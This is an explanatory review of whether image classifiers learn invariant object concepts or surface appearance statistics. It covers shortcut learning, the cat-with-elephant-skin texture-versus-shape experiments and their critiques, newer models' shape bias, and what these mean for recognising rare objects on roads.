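# Do image classifiers learn invariant object concepts or appearance statistics, and why rare objects are hard for them

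## What the question asks and what each answer predicts

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and gives a probability for each label on a list, such as "cat", "bicycle" or "bus". Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for telling a cat from a dog. Today the model is nearly always a deep neural network, which has many layers of simple computing units with adjustable connections. Trained classifiers do very well on new pictures of the kind they trained on, but researchers disagree about what they have learned.

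One answer is that the network has learned invariant object concepts, which are internal representations that each respond to one kind of object across its poses, surfaces and settings, and not to other kinds. The other is that it has learned appearance statistics, which are the regularities of texture, colour, local pattern and background that go with a label in the training pictures. Either kind of network would correctly label a cow in a meadow, but the two would differ when something about the picture is unusual. This matters in practice because of the rare-object problem, in which classifiers recognise a pedestrian or an obstacle less reliably if the training pictures seldom contained it or if it appears in an odd form. Object detectors, the related models that locate and label the objects in a scene for driving systems, have the same problem.

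### How a classifier learns

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review of deep learning, use the example of a system that sorts pictures of houses, cars, people and pets. A picture enters the network as a grid of pixel values. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and passes them through a simple non-linear function. The last layer has one unit per label, and each of these units produces a score, zⱼ for label j. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

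P(j | x) = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

P(j | x) is the probability the network assigns to label j for picture x. Before training, the weights are random, so the probabilities don't indicate what the picture shows.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, which for a single picture is −log P(y | x), where x is the picture and y is the label a person gave it. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. An algorithm called backpropagation works out, for each weight, whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss. The training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss and goes on to the next small batch of pictures. *Deep Neural Networks* (Kriegeskorte, 2015) describes the network that won the field's main competition in 2012 and made the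 method dominant. It had 60 million weights, and its builders trained it for six days on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories from a collection called ImageNet, going through the set 90 times.

This loss depends on the picture only through the probability the network gives the correct label. If two networks both give "cow" a probability of 0.9 for the same photograph, one because of the animal's outline and the other because of the grass, they get the same loss. The formula therefore doesn't determine which property of the picture a network must use. Only the training pictures could do that, by including enough cases where one property appears without the other.

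Engineers can supply some of those cases by hand. The builders of the 2012 network added shifted and mirrored copies of every photograph with the same label, which in effect trained the network to ignore position and left-right direction. This works for changes that a simple program can make to a picture, but putting a cow on a beach is harder.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a very simple demonstration in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy dropped to the level of guessing, because it had learned the positions rather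 than the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have separated the stars from the moons, because the moons were smaller.

They call a rule of this sort a shortcut. It succeeds on the training pictures and on test pictures from the same source, but fails on pictures that differ from them in some systematic way. The standard test of a classifier measures its accuracy on pictures held back from training. These are usually a random sample of the same collection, so they contain the same coincidences. A high score therefore shows that the network has found some rule that works in that collection, but not which rule.

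The loss partly explains why a network takes the shortcut when the better rule is also available. Each training picture pushes up the score for its right label with a strength proportional to 1 − P(y | x). Once green grass alone has brought "cow" to 0.99 for nearly every cow in the set, that push is a hundredth of its greatest size, and little remains to drive the learning of horns and legs. Geirhos and colleagues note that the cross-entropy loss encourages networks to stop learning once they have a simple predictor. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026), a study of how image-processing networks pick up traces of the camera, reviews evidence for the stronger claim that networks rely on simple features even where more informative ones are present, if the informative ones are more complex to learn. The network's design also matters. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit. A convolutional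 network, which applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in the picture, could not have taken that particular shortcut.

An appearance statistic is a shortcut only if the classifier was meant to learn a different rule, and in some fields the label refers to the surface pattern itself. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) makes this point about tasks where the relevant information is a fine pattern repeated across the whole image, with no central object whose outline could matter. For a pedestrian in a road, however, the label is meant to depend on the person, whatever their coat looks like.

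### Invariance, and why it is not enough

The first answer needs a more exact statement. A nuisance transformation is a change to an image that leaves the correct label the same: a new background, dimmer light, a rotation. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, write the requirement on a good classifier as

P(· | x) = P(· | x′)

for every x′ that a nuisance transformation can produce from x. The dot stands for the whole list of labels, so the condition is stricter than it may look. If a dog on a lawn gets 0.80 for "dog" and 0.15 for "wolf", the same dog in a kitchen must get 0.80 and 0.15 as well; a "dog" verdict at 0.55 would break the equation. Real networks satisfy it only to a degree, and the degree can differ from one transformation to another and from one class to another.

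A model that gives each of 1,000 labels a probability of 0.001 for every image satisfies the equation for every transformation, but it is useless. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio, 2015) uses this trivial case to motivate a second requirement, selectivity. If μ(I) is the representation that a model computes from an image I, invariance means that two images have the same μ if one is a transformation of the other. Selectivity is the converse, that two images have the same μ only if one is a transformation of the other.

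An object concept needs both invariance and selectivity, but the selectivity is looser. Under the strict definition, two different dogs would need separate representations, since no change of lighting or position turns one into the other. A concept of "dog" has to group them together while still excluding wolves. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses and places may have very little in common pixel by pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose on similar backgrounds may be almost identical. A classifier has to ignore the large differences between the Samoyed photographs and respond to the small difference between the dog and the wolf. A network can fail by being insufficiently invariant, or by being so invariant that it gives the same output for images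 that no person would call the same.

Invariance also connects the dispute with rarity, because a learner that has it needs fewer labelled examples. Anselmi and colleagues calculate the saving for a simple case, in which an object fills a window of k × k pixels somewhere on a plain background of p × p pixels. A linear learner that has to handle every position needs a number of examples proportional to p². If something centres the object first, the number is proportional to k², which is smaller by a factor of (p/k)². For an object 56 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, the saving from position alone is 16-fold. The calculation assumes perfect centring and doesn't explain how a network would learn to do it. It also covers only shifts in position, which are easier to handle than rotation because turning a solid object reveals surfaces that the first photograph did not contain. Anselmi and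 colleagues' basic result applies to transformations that can always be undone and combined, and they give views of an object rotating in three dimensions as an example outside that class. Such rotation matters a great deal for recognising people and vehicles on a road.

### Why many expected concepts, and why others doubted

In 2015 the first answer was close to the textbook account. LeCun and colleagues described a first layer that detects edges, a second that detects small arrangements of edges, a third that may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers that detect objects as combinations of those parts. Kriegeskorte wrote that the network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category".

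This was a reasonable reading of the evidence. Visualisations of what activated individual units showed that those near the input responded to edges and those near the output to faces, bodies, cars and buildings. The design of the networks also supported this reading. After each stage of pattern detection, many networks keep only the strongest response within a small neighbourhood, so a small shift of the object has little effect on later layers. Across many models, the ones that recognised objects best also had internal representations most like those of the inferior temporal cortex, a region that primates use to recognise objects. People recognise objects mainly by shape, and it seemed natural that the models most like people would do the same.

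Kriegeskorte also cautioned that researchers had picked the units in the published pictures because they were easy to interpret, so they may be exceptions, and that a name like "face detector" can make a unit sound more clear-cut than it is. One of his examples can also support the view that classifiers learn appearance statistics. The 2012 network had units that responded to text and to faces, although neither was among its 1,000 categories. He supposed that these units helped because text and faces are statistically related to some of those categories. A unit that raises the probability of one object because another often appears with it has learned a regularity of the training pictures, however abstract the unit looks.

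The doubters started from the finding that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make a network give a wrong label with high confidence, which is odd if the network has grasped what a cat is. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, asked how a network without abstract concepts could still do so well on new pictures. They proposed that training and test pictures share many superficial cues, so a model can score highly by learning those cues. To test this, they changed the surface statistics of two standard sets of small images, one of house numbers and one of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, while keeping the objects the same. They filtered out some of the spatial frequencies, the coarse and fine patterns of variation that make up an image. This gave three versions of each set: the original, one without the fine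 patterns, and one without a random tenth of all the patterns. People could still recognise the contents easily. Networks trained on one version and tested on the others lost up to 28% in accuracy, and more than doubling the number of layers, from 92 to 200, barely helped.

That is good evidence that the networks depended on surface statistics. It is weaker evidence that they had nothing else. When Jo and Bengio trained on all three versions together, the gap closed, and they doubted that even this network had learned concepts. They may have been right, but the move shows a danger in the whole debate. If failure on an unfamiliar kind of picture counts as proof of statistics, and success after wider training counts as more statistics, no result could ever favour the other side. (They also conceded that it is unfair to compare a network with a person, who has seen objects in an enormous range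 of lights and positions.)

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the disagreement testable in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by contrasting a "shape hypothesis" with a "texture hypothesis". Texture here means a surface pattern, such as fur, whose statistics are the same across a region. This contrast covers only part of the wider question, because background is also an appearance statistic, and a network could respond to shape and still fail whenever the object is upside down.

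### Five points on which the answers part

**Conflicting cues.** One test puts the surface of one kind of object on the outline of another, as in the well-known picture of a cat with elephant skin. A network with a concept of "cat" that holds across surfaces should label the picture "cat", while one that relies on the textures that usually go with each label should label it "elephant". Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that a network may follow the more salient cue when the two conflict, yet still depend on the other in ordinary pictures. They prefer to remove one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy falls.

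**Rearranged parts.** Cutting a photograph of a car into squares and shuffling them keeps the paint, glass and wheel rims but destroys the car's overall shape. Accuracy should collapse on such images if the label depends on how parts make up a whole, but should fall only a little if it depends on a tally of local patterns. The size of the squares matters, because small ones also cut through the contours of a wheel or a headlamp. A network might well use the local shape of small parts and neglect the global shape they make together. It would then fit neither answer neatly, because it would have learned more than texture but less than a concept of the object.

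Showing a classifier familiar objects in new poses and places is the most direct test of invariance, and the closest to what a classifier meets on the road. If it has learned an invariant concept, it should recognise a bus on its side or a cow on a beach about as accurately as it does in the usual pose or setting. If it has learned appearance statistics, accuracy should fall, and the errors should drift towards labels whose training pictures share the new background or outline. A modest fall is weak evidence for either answer, since people are also slower to recognise things out of context, as Geirhos and colleagues point out in their paper on shortcuts.

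**Transfer to rare classes.** Most large image collections have many pictures of a few head classes and few pictures of each class in a long tail. Darkness affects a street sweeper much as it affects a car. If a network has learned from thousands of cars to separate the object from the light, we might expect it to do the same for the sweeper after a handful of pictures. If it has instead learned, class by class, what each label's pictures tend to look like, the car pictures will help little. Unlike the other predictions, this one assumes that a network with object concepts has a general ability to separate objects from their circumstances. A network could have an excellent concept of "car" and none of "street sweeper", so poor transfer is evidence against that general ability but is compatible with good concepts of common objects.

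**Number of examples.** If a classifier already has the invariance, each new picture stands for all its transformed versions, so accuracy on a class should rise steeply over the first few examples and then level off. Without it, accuracy depends on how much of the range of appearances the pictures cover. Ten poses, ten kinds of light and ten backgrounds make a thousand combinations. A network can fill in between similar combinations, so it doesn't need to see them all, but accuracy should keep climbing with more pictures, and varied pictures should help much more than near-copies.

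If the second answer is right, having few examples does further harm because incidental properties can match a class by chance. Suppose a hundred such properties, including a wet road, a parked van and a low sun, each appear in half of all street pictures. In a class with five pictures, each property has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five, so about three of the hundred will appear in every picture by chance. In a class with 5,000 pictures, none will. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) reports an effect in this direction. It uses heat maps of the image regions that contribute most to a label, and finds that the scarcity of examples in tail classes can lead to shortcuts dominating the maps.

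A network need not fall on the same side of all five. It may recognise objects despite changes in lighting but not in pose, or it may learn something like a concept of "dog" but only a loose set of colours and backgrounds for "snowplough".

### Four troubles under one name

"Rare object" covers several situations on a street, and the two answers do not bear equally on all of them.

A horse-drawn carriage may belong to a rare class, one that has a label but only a few examples in the training set. The questions about transfer and numbers then apply directly, because we want to know how well a network can recognize carriages after training on a few of them and many cars.

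Pedestrians are one of the most common classes, but a pedestrian lying in the road or wearing an inflatable dinosaur costume has a rare appearance. Even a huge number of training examples may not help a classifier recognize such a pedestrian if nearly all of them show people upright and in ordinary clothes. Zhou and colleagues describe the same problem with a classifier whose training pictures of dogs all show grassy fields, and which might then be confused by a dog in a house. Counts of examples per class do not reveal this problem, but learning an invariant concept would solve it.

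In 2018, a test vehicle struck and killed a person walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Someone pushing a loaded bicycle is ambiguous to a system with the labels "pedestrian" and "bicycle", because both fit. An even split of the probability between them may describe the scene accurately, and better invariance would not remove that split. The difficulty comes from treating the two labels as mutually exclusive, and from how the rest of the vehicle responds to a divided or changing classification.

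A mattress that has fallen off a lorry is an unknown object if the system's labels cover only vehicles, people and animals. The softmax makes the probabilities of those labels add up to 1, so the system may give one of them a high probability even though none fits. Perfect concepts of every listed class would at best keep all the scores low, and the softmax would still turn those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Adding "mattress" to the labels, with twenty photographs, would make the mattress a member of a rare class instead of an unknown object.

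## The cat with elephant skin and the dispute over texture and shape

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues asked people and networks to label pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. People nearly always named the shape, while networks trained on ImageNet mostly named the texture. Burgert and colleagues reject the conclusion that these networks are biased toward texture, but they count it among the most influential claims about how networks and people see differently. Much of the later argument is about the test pictures, because small changes in how researchers make them greatly change the results.

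### How the test works

Geirhos and colleagues made the pictures by style transfer, which combines the content of one picture with the style of another. The program adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step until the image produces approximately the same responses as the content picture in the deeper layers of a trained network, which keeps the main contours in place. At the same time, it approximately matches the correlations between the network's pattern detectors, averaged over the whole image, to those of the style picture. Averaging discards where each pattern occurred, so the new image takes on the texture of the style picture but not its layout.

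The content pictures were 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle, truck and airplane. The style pictures were 48 textures, three per category. The researchers used only pictures that all four networks in the study labelled correctly. They then made 1,280 mixed pictures, five for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category. They excluded 80 of these from the analysis because the shape and texture came from the same category.

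One of the networks, a 50-layer convolutional network called ResNet-50, labeled the ordinary photograph of the cat "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1%. For the same cat in elephant skin, the network's top three labels were "Indian elephant" at 63.9%, "indri" (a lemur) at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. The other 997 labels, including every kind of cat, shared the remaining 0.1% or so.

The study had 97 human observers across nine experiments, but only ten took the main test with conflicting cues. Each of the ten saw all 1,280 pictures. On each trial, they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds to fix their gaze, the picture for 300 milliseconds (200 according to the paper's appendix), and then a pattern of visual noise. They had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons and were told that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks chose among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which the researchers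 grouped into the same 16 categories.

Each answer matches the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one of the two:

shape bias = N(shape) / (N(shape) + N(texture))

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports the separate rates for another ResNet-50. That network named the shape in 11.7% of the pictures and the texture in 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%. The calculation leaves out the other 40% of its answers, which matched neither cue, so the figure can be misleading. A network that named the shape in 6% of the pictures and the texture in 2% would have a shape bias of 75%, even though it named neither in the other 92%.

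In the 2018 test, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet (which won the 2012 competition), 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A larger ResNet trained on a different collection, Open Images, was similarly biased towards texture.

Geirhos and colleagues had also tried simpler tests, showing the same objects as black silhouettes and as line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing even if it knows the shape, because the drawing looks unlike anything in its training set. The conflicting pictures were meant to reduce this problem, since they have the colours and surface detail of photographs. To check whether people were simply following a convention about what to name, the researchers told ten more observers to ignore the shapes and click on the texture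 category. These observers still showed a substantial shape bias.

### Changing the training pictures

A preference for texture could come from the design of convolutional networks or from the pictures they train on. To separate these two explanations, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which every photograph was repainted in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A cat might now have the brushwork of a seascape. Texture no longer helped to predict the label, but the object's overall shape usually remained recognizable.

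ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. The network's design was the same in both cases, so it can't be what forces a ResNet-50 to follow texture. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that ImageNet allows a shortcut: "If textures are sufficient, why should a CNN [convolutional neural network] learn much else?" They supported this with networks that could use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which had the right label among their top five answers for 70% of images in ImageNet and 10% in the stylised version.

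ResNet-50 also generalised better from stylised pictures to photographs than the other way round. By the same top-five measure, it scored 82.6% on photographs after training on stylised pictures, but only 16.4% on stylised pictures after training on photographs. The network trained on stylised pictures may have been helped by starting from weights already trained on ImageNet. A network trained and tested on photographs scored 92.9%.

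It is less clear that the stylised network had learned a concept of each object. Repainting a photograph while keeping its label teaches the network to ignore one nuisance transformation, as adding mirrored copies to the training set does. The test pictures also came from style transfer. The researchers used a different transfer method for the training pictures to guard against this overlap, but the network had still been trained on many pictures with misleading surfaces. Its shape bias of 81% shows that it had learned to discount surfaces, which is only one of the things an invariant object concept requires.

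Hermann and colleagues found that far more ordinary changes also raise shape bias. They first tested whether shape is harder for networks to learn than texture, using large letters made up of small copies of another letter, such as an H made of small S's. The large letter served as the shape and the small one as the texture, and both came from the same alphabet. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter than the small one.

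They then looked at how engineers prepare ImageNet pictures for training. The standard program cuts a random rectangle from each photograph, which may cover as little as 8% of it, and enlarges the rectangle to full size. A crop that small may contain a patch of fur and no outline, but it still has the label "dog". When Hermann and colleagues used crops from the centre instead, the shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. Distorting the colours and adding blur and noise to half of the pictures also helped, and the effects added up:

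| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape named | Texture named | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often, and longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

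The final network classified the conflicting pictures by shape more often than by texture, although it was trained without any paintings. Its accuracy on human sketches of the ImageNet categories also rose, from 22.4% to 30.5%. But it chose the shape category for only 38.3% of the conflicting pictures, and its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points. Texture is useful for classifying ordinary ImageNet photographs, so a network that ignores more of it does worse on them.

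Hermann and colleagues concluded that the data matter more than the network's design. The design still has some effect, since AlexNet and VGG-16 had shape biases of 42.9% and 17.2% after training on the same photographs. The study also found that the later layers of networks contained more information about shape than the networks' answers reflected. A network that answers "elephant" may therefore still represent something about the cat's outline but give it little weight in its final layers.

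### Is the contest between the cues fair?

Style transfer covers the whole picture with elephant skin, including the background, while the cat occupies only part of it. Burgert and colleagues argue that this favours texture, because convolutional networks add up evidence from every position in the image.

Wolff and Wolff (2022) measured the effect in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*. They took the original test pictures, painted the background white so that only the object kept its borrowed texture, and gave them to a standard ResNet-50. The same network's shape bias rose from 21.4% to 66.3%. Then halving the object's width raised it to 87.7%. They had predicted this second rise because halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured surface. Shrinking the objects also reduced the share of pictures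 for which the network named either the shape or the texture, from 66.3% to 57.1%, so part of the second rise comes from a smaller set of recognisable pictures. Painting the background white barely changed that share, so the first rise doesn't have this problem.

They also ran a more controlled experiment with artificial pictures. Each class had two features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle, and either was enough to identify it. After training a small network, they tested it on pictures that combined features from different classes. The network tended to predict the class whose feature covered more pixels, whether that feature was a shape, texture or colour. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, its bias between those two features reversed.

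A later study, *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), reports a similar effect of the background. Masking the background with white raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did, so one cannot tell from the score alone which change was made.

These results make it hard to treat 22% as a fixed property of ResNet-50. They don't remove the difference between networks and people, though, because the people saw the same textured backgrounds and still chose the shape 95.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues had also tried pictures in which texture filled only an object's silhouette, and found that the networks preferred texture less strongly. Wolff and Wolff point out that a filled silhouette loses the contours inside the object, such as the line of a cat's leg against its body, which their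 masked pictures keep. Wolff and Wolff did not test people on the masked pictures, so the size of the remaining gap between networks and people is unknown.

Another problem is that some of the texture images contain shapes. A photograph can show elephant skin as a uniform surface, but a bottle or a clock has no comparable texture. Eleven of the 16 categories are artificial objects, and for many of these Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of many copies of the object side by side, because a crowd of bottles has roughly the same statistics everywhere, which fits their definition of texture. As a result, an airplane with "clock texture" has pieces of clock faces all over it. A network that answers "clock" is counted as using texture, although it may have recognised the round outline of a clock. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) traces such contours in white on several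 of the original pictures to show how much shape the "texture" contains. The cat with elephant skin is therefore one of the cleaner examples, and the average over all 16 categories is harder to interpret.

Burgert and colleagues also object to the icons people clicked. The icons showed each category's outline, which may have led undecided observers to look for an outline. This is plausible, but it probably isn't enough to explain the result, because people strongly favored shape even when told to name the texture. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their own experiment, but it had no conflicting pictures, so it doesn't show how much difference the icons made.

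### Taking one cue away at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting the cues against each other, and measured how much accuracy remained. They used ordinary photographs, 50 for each of the same 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. The squares in a 3 × 3 grid are about 75 pixels wide and can hold an entire head or wheel, so shuffling them mainly destroys the global shape. A 6 × 6 grid has squares about 37 pixels wide and cuts through the smaller parts as well. To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour. This smooths fur or gravel but leaves strong edges fairly sharp. They removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale.

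Twenty people each saw any given photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
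| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network first combines information from neighbouring positions. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and the version in this test uses a vision transformer to process images.

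With basic training, ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when the texture was smoothed, but 28% when small squares of the picture were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues infer that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that this was mistaken for a preference for texture in the 2018 experiment. They also show that the dependence is not built into the design, since the same network kept 62% on the shuffling test after modern training. That training goes through the pictures many more times and alters them more heavily, for example by erasing parts or pasting in pieces of other pictures. As they acknowledge, some of these alterations resemble the shuffling test, so part of the improvement may come from practice on similar pictures.

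The two percentages for ResNet-50 are not quite comparable, because the alterations differ in strength. By the study's measures, a nearly identical filter left about 52% of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. A network would have to depend very heavily on texture for the filter to hurt it as much as the shuffle. Shuffling also creates false edges where unrelated squares meet. Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing the same grid lines over intact pictures. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet-50 to 54% of its original accuracy, and full shuffling reduced it to 7%. The false edges therefore account for a considerable part of the damage, but not all of it.

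The choice of photographs matters too. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had labelled with the greatest confidence, so they probably show typical objects with several clear cues. A classifier can still recognise such an object from the other cues when its texture is removed. When Burgert and colleagues ran the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, average relative accuracy was 62% after smoothing and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle. Shuffling still did more damage than smoothing, and accuracy depended more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes. But the loss from smoothing was nearly twice as large as in the earlier test. Either the less selective choice of pictures or the finer distinctions between classes could be responsible, since both changed together.

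The two experiments' measurements can both be correct. Suppose a network's score for "cat" gets 3 points from the contours of ears and paws and 2 from fur, and no other label scores more than 1. Without the fur, "cat" still wins with 3 points. If elephant skin fills the picture and gives "elephant" 4 points, "elephant" wins. This network follows texture when texture and shape conflict, but relies more on local shape in ordinary photographs.

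Even if Burgert and colleagues are right about local shape, the network may still lack an object concept. The contour of a cat's ear is a local pattern that usually goes with the label "cat" in the training pictures, so it is as much an appearance statistic as fur is. A network with a concept of a cat would also use how the parts fit together, and would recognise the animal in positions where its ears look different or are out of view. The suppression test doesn't measure these abilities. People kept 96.5% of their accuracy when the pictures were shuffled in a 3 × 3 grid, because a single square showing a dog's face is enough to choose "dog" from a list of 16 very different categories. A high score on the shuffled pictures can therefore come from either a full understanding of how dogs look or a good detector of dog faces.

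The study weakens the claim that texture alone explains what these networks do, and supports the view that the training pictures matter a great deal. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on satellite and aerial photographs, it became much more sensitive to smoothing, and on several kinds of medical image it depended more on colour.

### When people and networks get the same score

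CLIP and the human observers both kept 76% of their accuracy with the 6 × 6 shuffle. They may still recognise objects differently, because two averages over 800 pictures can match even when the errors fall on different pictures. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work by Geirhos and others in which even robust models made different errors from people. A comparison of visual strategies therefore has to examine which pictures each side gets wrong, as well as how many.

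The test conditions also have to be alike. Geirhos and colleagues gave people and networks the same images and the same 16 categories. They showed people the noise pattern after each image to limit the feedback that the brain uses when it has longer to look, because the networks in their study processed each image in a single pass. This makes the comparison of quick recognition fairer, but it provides less evidence of how well a person recognises a strange object after a few seconds.

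The scoring rule can strongly affect how networks compare with people. In the suppression test, a network's answer counted only if its probability exceeded 0.5, while people could choose any category or click "not clear". When Burgert and colleagues instead took each network's most probable category, ResNet-50's score rose from 28% to 36%. The score of ConvNeXtV2, a recent convolutional network, rose from 65% to 75%, almost the human level. The ranking of the cues stayed the same.

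The 2018 experiment let people and networks answer as they liked, so it measured a preference. Geirhos and colleagues tested how flexible the human preference was by changing the instructions. An ordinary classifier cannot take instructions, so the nearest equivalent is to train it on a task in which shape is the right answer, as Hermann and colleagues did with the letters. Their networks learned the task easily. The original result therefore shows that the networks did not use shape much after training on ImageNet, but leaves open whether they were able to.

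Finally, Jo and Bengio conceded that people and classifiers learn from different visual experience. A standard ImageNet classifier is trained mostly on well-lit photographs, and Hermann and colleagues suggest that the apparent difference between human and machine vision may come mainly from such differences in what each learns from. If so, the experiment is still good evidence about the classifiers engineers use, but weaker evidence about what convolutional networks could learn from a richer set of pictures.

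### Newer models

Since 2018, models have generally come to rely more on shape. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues, 2025) ran the original conflict test on 43 classifiers. The convolutional networks VGG-19 and ResNet-101 had shape biases of 12.4% and 18.1%, while a standard vision transformer reached 45.5% and EVA02, a large recent one, reached 54.2%. The two groups overlap, however. RegNetY, a modern convolutional network, scored 45.6%, and Swin, another transformer, scored only 32.1%.

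Training on captions doesn't produce a high shape bias by itself either. In the same study, a version of CLIP with a vision transformer scored 56.4%, and one with a convolutional network scored 24.6%. Since both learned from images and captions, the network's design seems to matter more here than it did in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

Large vision-language models can answer questions about a picture in words. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed a wide range of these models the conflicting pictures with a list of the 16 categories and asked which category best described each picture. The models' shape biases ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with about 60% for a large CLIP model and 96% for people. When the researchers asked for a short description instead, the average shape bias hardly changed.

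Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that adding a language model changes how a system uses visual cues, but the effect in their results is inconsistent. Most of the systems they tested contain a CLIP-type model that processes the picture before the language model receives it, so they could compare each of these systems with its visual part alone. Among eleven pairs, the full system had a significantly higher shape bias in two and a significantly lower one in two. Most of the shape bias therefore seems to be present before the language model is involved.

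Rewording the question could also lower one model's shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little effect on its accuracy. Models were usually easier to steer towards texture than towards shape. These shifts suggest that the visual part of the model passes on information about both cues, and that the wording affects which one decides the answer. The study included GPT-4V and the first version of Gemini Pro Vision. Their developers have since released several generations of newer models, so the exact figures are out of date.

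A few approaches raise shape bias further. Gavrikov and colleagues report that the only models known at the time to match the human level were image generators adapted as classifiers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) instead changes the training sequence to imitate the development of human sight. Comparing its figures with others requires care, because the paper calculates shape bias for each category and reports the median, whereas researchers often apply the 2018 formula to all the answers together.

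### Does a preference for shape make a classifier more reliable?

Geirhos and colleagues thought that a network relying on shape would cope better with distorted images, because rain, snow and camera noise disturb fine patterns but leave an object's outline much the same. In their tests, the network trained on stylised pictures did better than the ordinary one on every distortion they tried except blur, including several kinds of noise and changes of contrast, although it had not trained on any of them.

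A broader test in the same paper gave a less clear result. It averaged the error over 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, motion blur and image compression. The ordinary ResNet-50 had an average error of 76.7. The network trained only on stylised pictures, which had the shape bias of 81%, did slightly worse, at 77.3. It did better on noise, snow and contrast, but worse on most kinds of blur, on brightness and on compression. Training on ordinary and stylised pictures together lowered the error to 69.3. The benefit may therefore come from the greater variety of training pictures rather than from the preference for shape. Burgert and colleagues cite other work in which stylised training improved robustness independently of shape bias.

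Across many models, shape bias and accuracy on distorted pictures tend to rise together. Heinert and colleagues ranked 43 classifiers on each measure and found a correlation of 0.79 between the two rankings. But newer models often differ from older ones in size, training data and training method, and any of these could raise both numbers. Some models also go against the trend. ConvNeXt L had a lower shape bias than CLIP with a vision transformer (34.8% versus 56.4%) but a higher average accuracy on the distorted pictures (78.4% versus 69.6%).

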